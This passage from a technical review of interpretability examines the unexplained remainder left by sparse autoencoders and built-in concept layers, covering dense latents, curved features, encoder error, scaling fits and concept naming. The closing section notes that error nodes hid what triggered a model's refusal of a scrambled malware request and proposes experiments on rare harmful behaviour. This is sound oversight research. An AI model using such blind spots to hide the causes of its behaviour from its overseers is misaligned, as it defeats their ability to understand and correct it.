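Some dictionaries learn such dense directions anyway. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed on Gemma 2 2B that these directions reflect structure in the model, rather than accidents of training as researchers used to suspect. They took all the directions active on more than 10% of tokens, removed the subspace they span from the hidden states, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. It learned almost no dense directions. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by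 an equal number of sparse directions, the new dictionary still learned dense ones.

Many of these directions come in pairs that point opposite ways. Activations cannot be negative, so a quantity that can move both up and down needs two entries.

Some of the pairs track position in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, near the output, raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Of the 100 tokens that the direction for R affected most, 98 began with R.

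These results concern dense structure that a dictionary did capture, so they are only indirect evidence about the remainder. But they make it less likely that the remaining dense structure is just noise. They also suggest that penalising frequent activation, as Gemma Scope 2 does, has a drawback, because the dictionary then has to spread this information over sparser directions or leave it out.

One remedy is to handle dense structure separately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this by removing the single direction with the most variation from the hidden states, training the dictionary on the rest, and adding the direction back to the reconstruction. This direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models tested.

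In Qwen-2.5-7B, where ordinary dictionaries missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, this cut the error by about a third, to roughly 22%. In the other models tested, it cut the error by only 0.8% to 4.9%. So one dense direction can account for much of the remainder in an extreme case, but most of the remainder has other causes.

Anyone who studies a remainder should check early for a dominant direction. If that direction holds 97% of the variance and the dictionary rebuilds it perfectly, an overall error of 0.5% means the dictionary misses 0.5/3, or about 17%, of the remaining variance.

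### Curved and multidimensional structure

Some concepts may not fit on a line. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. A circle is a natural way to represent something that repeats, such as the days of the week.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained small dictionaries on points from a circle. Adding directions let the dictionaries cover the circle with many narrow entries, which slightly lowered the training loss.

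Suppose the circle has radius 1 and only one direction can be active at a time. With four evenly spaced directions, the worst-placed point is 45 degrees from the nearest one, and its squared error is 0.5. Eight directions reduce this error to 0.15, and 16 reduce it to 0.04. Adding more directions keeps shrinking the error but never brings it to zero.

However, if two directions can be active together, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to rebuild every point on the circle exactly. Shi and colleagues make the same point more generally. Fitting curved structure more closely can require more directions, but curvature alone does not prove that some error must always remain.

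Curvature could still enlarge the unexplained part indirectly, because a dictionary that uses more directions to cover a common circle finely has fewer left for rare concepts.

### Errors of the encoder

A dictionary can contain the right directions while its encoder assigns them the wrong activations. The encoder has to compute each direction's activation in a single step, with one weighted sum and one threshold, even when several directions overlap.

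Engels and colleagues tested how much the encoder contributes to the unexplained part by keeping the directions and replacing the encoder with a search. For each hidden state, the search added directions one at a time and readjusted the activations, using as many directions as the encoder had. This lowered the unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left nonlinear error almost unchanged.

A poor choice of activations thus seems to explain little of the remainder. But the search was greedy and may have missed the best combination, so the result is a lower limit on the encoder's error. The directions themselves may also be slightly wrong, which a better choice of activations cannot fix.

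Information from other parts of the model helped a little more. The reconstructions of the previous layer's hidden state and of the attention and MLP outputs each predicted between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6 and 10% of the total error. Someone building an attribution graph could use such predictions to shrink the error nodes slightly.

### The remainder in a built-in concept layer

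Nobody appears to have done the same linear and nonlinear analysis on Steerling's remainder. The evidence for built-in concepts comes from changing the design and observing the effect, and two of the results seem to conflict.

Madsen and colleagues trained a small model without a remainder. Its HellaSwag accuracy was about 31%, compared with 36% with a remainder, and its loss stayed worse throughout training. But Guide Labs reported that deleting the remainder from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

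The experiments address different questions. The first is about what a model needs during training. A remainder can give the output map information that the model's predicted concepts fail to carry and that would otherwise be lost, so the rest of the network can learn normally while the concepts improve.

The second experiment tests what a finished model still depends on. By then Steerling had trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, compared with at most 30 billion for the small model. Dropout had also repeatedly removed random parts of the remainder, so the model had learned to predict with some of it missing. A channel can be important during training but unnecessary afterwards.

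The difference in size may matter too, and benchmarks are an imprecise measure. A cleaner comparison would be to test the small model with and without the remainder after training. If deleting the remainder hardly changed its accuracy, the explanation based on training would be much stronger.

Part of the remainder can also come from the design of the concept layer. In a small model, building all the discovered directions from the same 256 vectors moved about a tenth of the logits' absolute size into the remainder, cutting the concept share from about 90% to 80%.

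Madsen and colleagues raised the number of discovered concepts from three to five times the number of known concepts, but the share did not improve. This makes sense if the 256 vectors are what limits the share, since extra directions built from them do not enlarge the subspace. A reader who sees a large remainder in such a model should therefore check the size of this subspace before concluding that the model's reasoning is hard to put into concepts.

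### Does scale remove the remainder?

For fitted dictionaries, the usual way to answer is to train several widths and extend the curve. Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error was best described by a formula with a constant term:

error = constant + A × (number of directions)^−β

The second term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the constant does not. Gao and colleagues speculated that the constant came from dense structure, such as random noise, that sparse directions cannot represent.

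Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Gemma dictionaries with about 60 active directions. The curve levelled off above the nonlinear error, which they assumed would stay constant as the dictionaries widened. If that extrapolation holds, even an extremely wide dictionary would leave some linear error as well as all of the nonlinear error.

This is evidence that adding directions alone will not eliminate the remainder at that level of sparsity, but it does not identify what would be left. In their September 2026 review of the field, Shi and colleagues still treat the origin of the constant as unresolved. They also warn that papers use "dark matter", the popular name for the unexplained part, for several different quantities.

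Steerling's evidence is even less settled. Madsen and colleagues measured the concept share in a series of small models and fitted two curves. One used only the total computing power C, and the other used the number of parameters P and the number of training tokens D separately:

share = limit − A × C^−β

share = limit − (A × P^−α + B × D^−β)

The constants differ between the two formulas. In both, the limit is the share that an infinitely large training run would reach.

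| Fit | Limit | 90% interval for the limit | Variation explained | Prediction for Steerling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power only | 1.000 | 0.851–1.000 | 50% | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| Parameters and tokens | 0.864 | 0.852–0.882 | 88% | 0.844 | 0.876 |

The first fit implies that increasing scale eventually removes the remainder, while the second implies that the concepts leave about 14% of the logits' absolute size unexplained at any scale. The measured value is almost exactly halfway between the two fits' predictions, so it does not favour either.

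The second curve fits the small models much better, but Steerling already exceeds the curve's supposed limit, though within the margin of error. After instruction tuning, the share rose to 0.893, which is above the whole interval, but that stage also changed the kind of text and the training procedure. The problem with the first curve is that its limit is the highest value a share can take, and Madsen and colleagues advise reading such limits as bounds rather than estimates.

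Every model in the series built its discovered concepts from 256 vectors, which may also have affected the result. These vectors could span 80% of the dimensions in the smallest model, whose hidden state has 320, but only 6% in Steerling, whose hidden state has 4,096. If this restriction keeps the share low in large models, the limit would come from the chosen design, and a larger subspace could raise it.

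The safest conclusion is that the share increased with scale over the range tested. Testing whether it approaches 100% would require several more models near Steerling's size. Even then, a share of logits would not be directly comparable with the dictionary results.

### Discovered concepts without a reliable name

A concept outside the remainder explains nothing to a reader who doesn't know what it represents. For example, a trace might attribute 20% of a logit to discovered concept 48,113 even though nobody knows what that concept represents.

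Guide Labs names these concepts from the tokens they promote. For a discovered concept with direction U and a token *y* with weights W_y, it calculates

promotion of *y* = U · W_y

for the whole vocabulary and looks at the highest-scoring tokens. If these share a theme, such as SQL keywords, the theme becomes the name. The method also turned up concepts for typing errors and for broken Unicode characters.

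For comparison, Guide Labs applied the same procedure to random neuron directions in three other models and found no clear pattern. This is a weak baseline because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Directions from a fitted dictionary would have been a harder test. Guide Labs also refers to thousands of new concepts, but the model has 101,196 discovered concepts, so the examples do not establish how many have a reliable name.

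Studies of fitted dictionaries show that naming a direction by the tokens it promotes can fail in two ways. The first occurs when the direction barely affects any particular token. Sun and colleagues found dense directions in Gemma 2 2B whose most promoted tokens were fragments the model had hardly seen in training. Names based on those tokens would have been meaningless, even though some of the directions had the clear function of controlling how confident the model was.

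These directions appear to work by changing how the hidden state is rescaled. Suppose the state is (3, 4) and only the first number affects the logits. Rescaling divides the state by its length, 5, so the first number becomes 0.6. If the second number is removed, the length falls to 3 and the first number becomes 1, which increases the differences between logits and makes the model more confident. When Sun and colleagues removed one such pair of directions, the model did become more confident, and the effect was much weaker when they held the scale fixed.

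Steerling's concept layer feeds directly into the linear output map, so a discovered concept cannot act in this way at the last step. The problem mainly affects dictionaries fitted before a rescaling step.

Other directions change meaning from one text to the next. One pair of opposite directions separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues amplified one side or the other and asked a language model to judge which side's examples the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80% when they came from other texts.

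Even a carefully chosen fixed name for such a direction would usually be wrong. Nobody seems to have checked how many of Steerling's discovered concepts behave like this. Listing the texts that activate each concept alongside the tokens it promotes would reveal some that do.

Unnamed concepts are therefore worth reporting separately. Suppose known concepts supply 30% of the absolute size of a logit, discovered concepts 58% and the remainder 12%. The concept share is 88%. But if checks support the names of only half of the discovered contribution, only 59% is explained in words. The other 41% is made up of the 29% from discovered concepts without supported names and the 12% remainder.

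### Why a small remainder can matter for rare behaviour

Average measures give rare events almost no weight. If a concept is active on one token in 100,000 and accounts for 20% of the variance on those tokens, a dictionary that misses it completely loses only about 0.0002 percentage points of its variance share. If leaving out the concept also raises the predictive loss by 5 on each of those tokens, which is a severe failure, the average loss rises by only 0.00005.

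Dictionaries are most likely to lack rare concepts, so the part of a hidden state that matters for an unusual request can end up in the unexplained remainder even when every summary figure looks good. Results from the medical dictionaries support this for rare subject matter. Errors also persist on the same tokens, which suggests that a somewhat wider general dictionary would not necessarily fix the problem.

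There is less evidence about rare behaviour itself. The closest case is the scrambled request for malware, where error nodes hid what had triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal. This shows the remainder can hide the cause of a safety-relevant answer, but it is a single example. None of these studies has shown that a rare harmful behaviour depends only on information in the remainder.

An experiment could test this by exchanging remainders. A researcher would take a prompt that produces the behaviour and a closely matched one that does not, keep the concepts of the second, and insert the remainder of the first:

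new hidden state = concepts from the ordinary prompt + remainder from the unusual prompt

If the behaviour appears when the unusual prompt's remainder is combined with the ordinary prompt's concepts, the remainder contains something that helps cause it. Swapping remainders between pairs of ordinary prompts would show how often the swap itself disrupts the model. Combining the unusual prompt's concepts with the ordinary prompt's remainder would show whether the listed concepts are enough to produce the behaviour.
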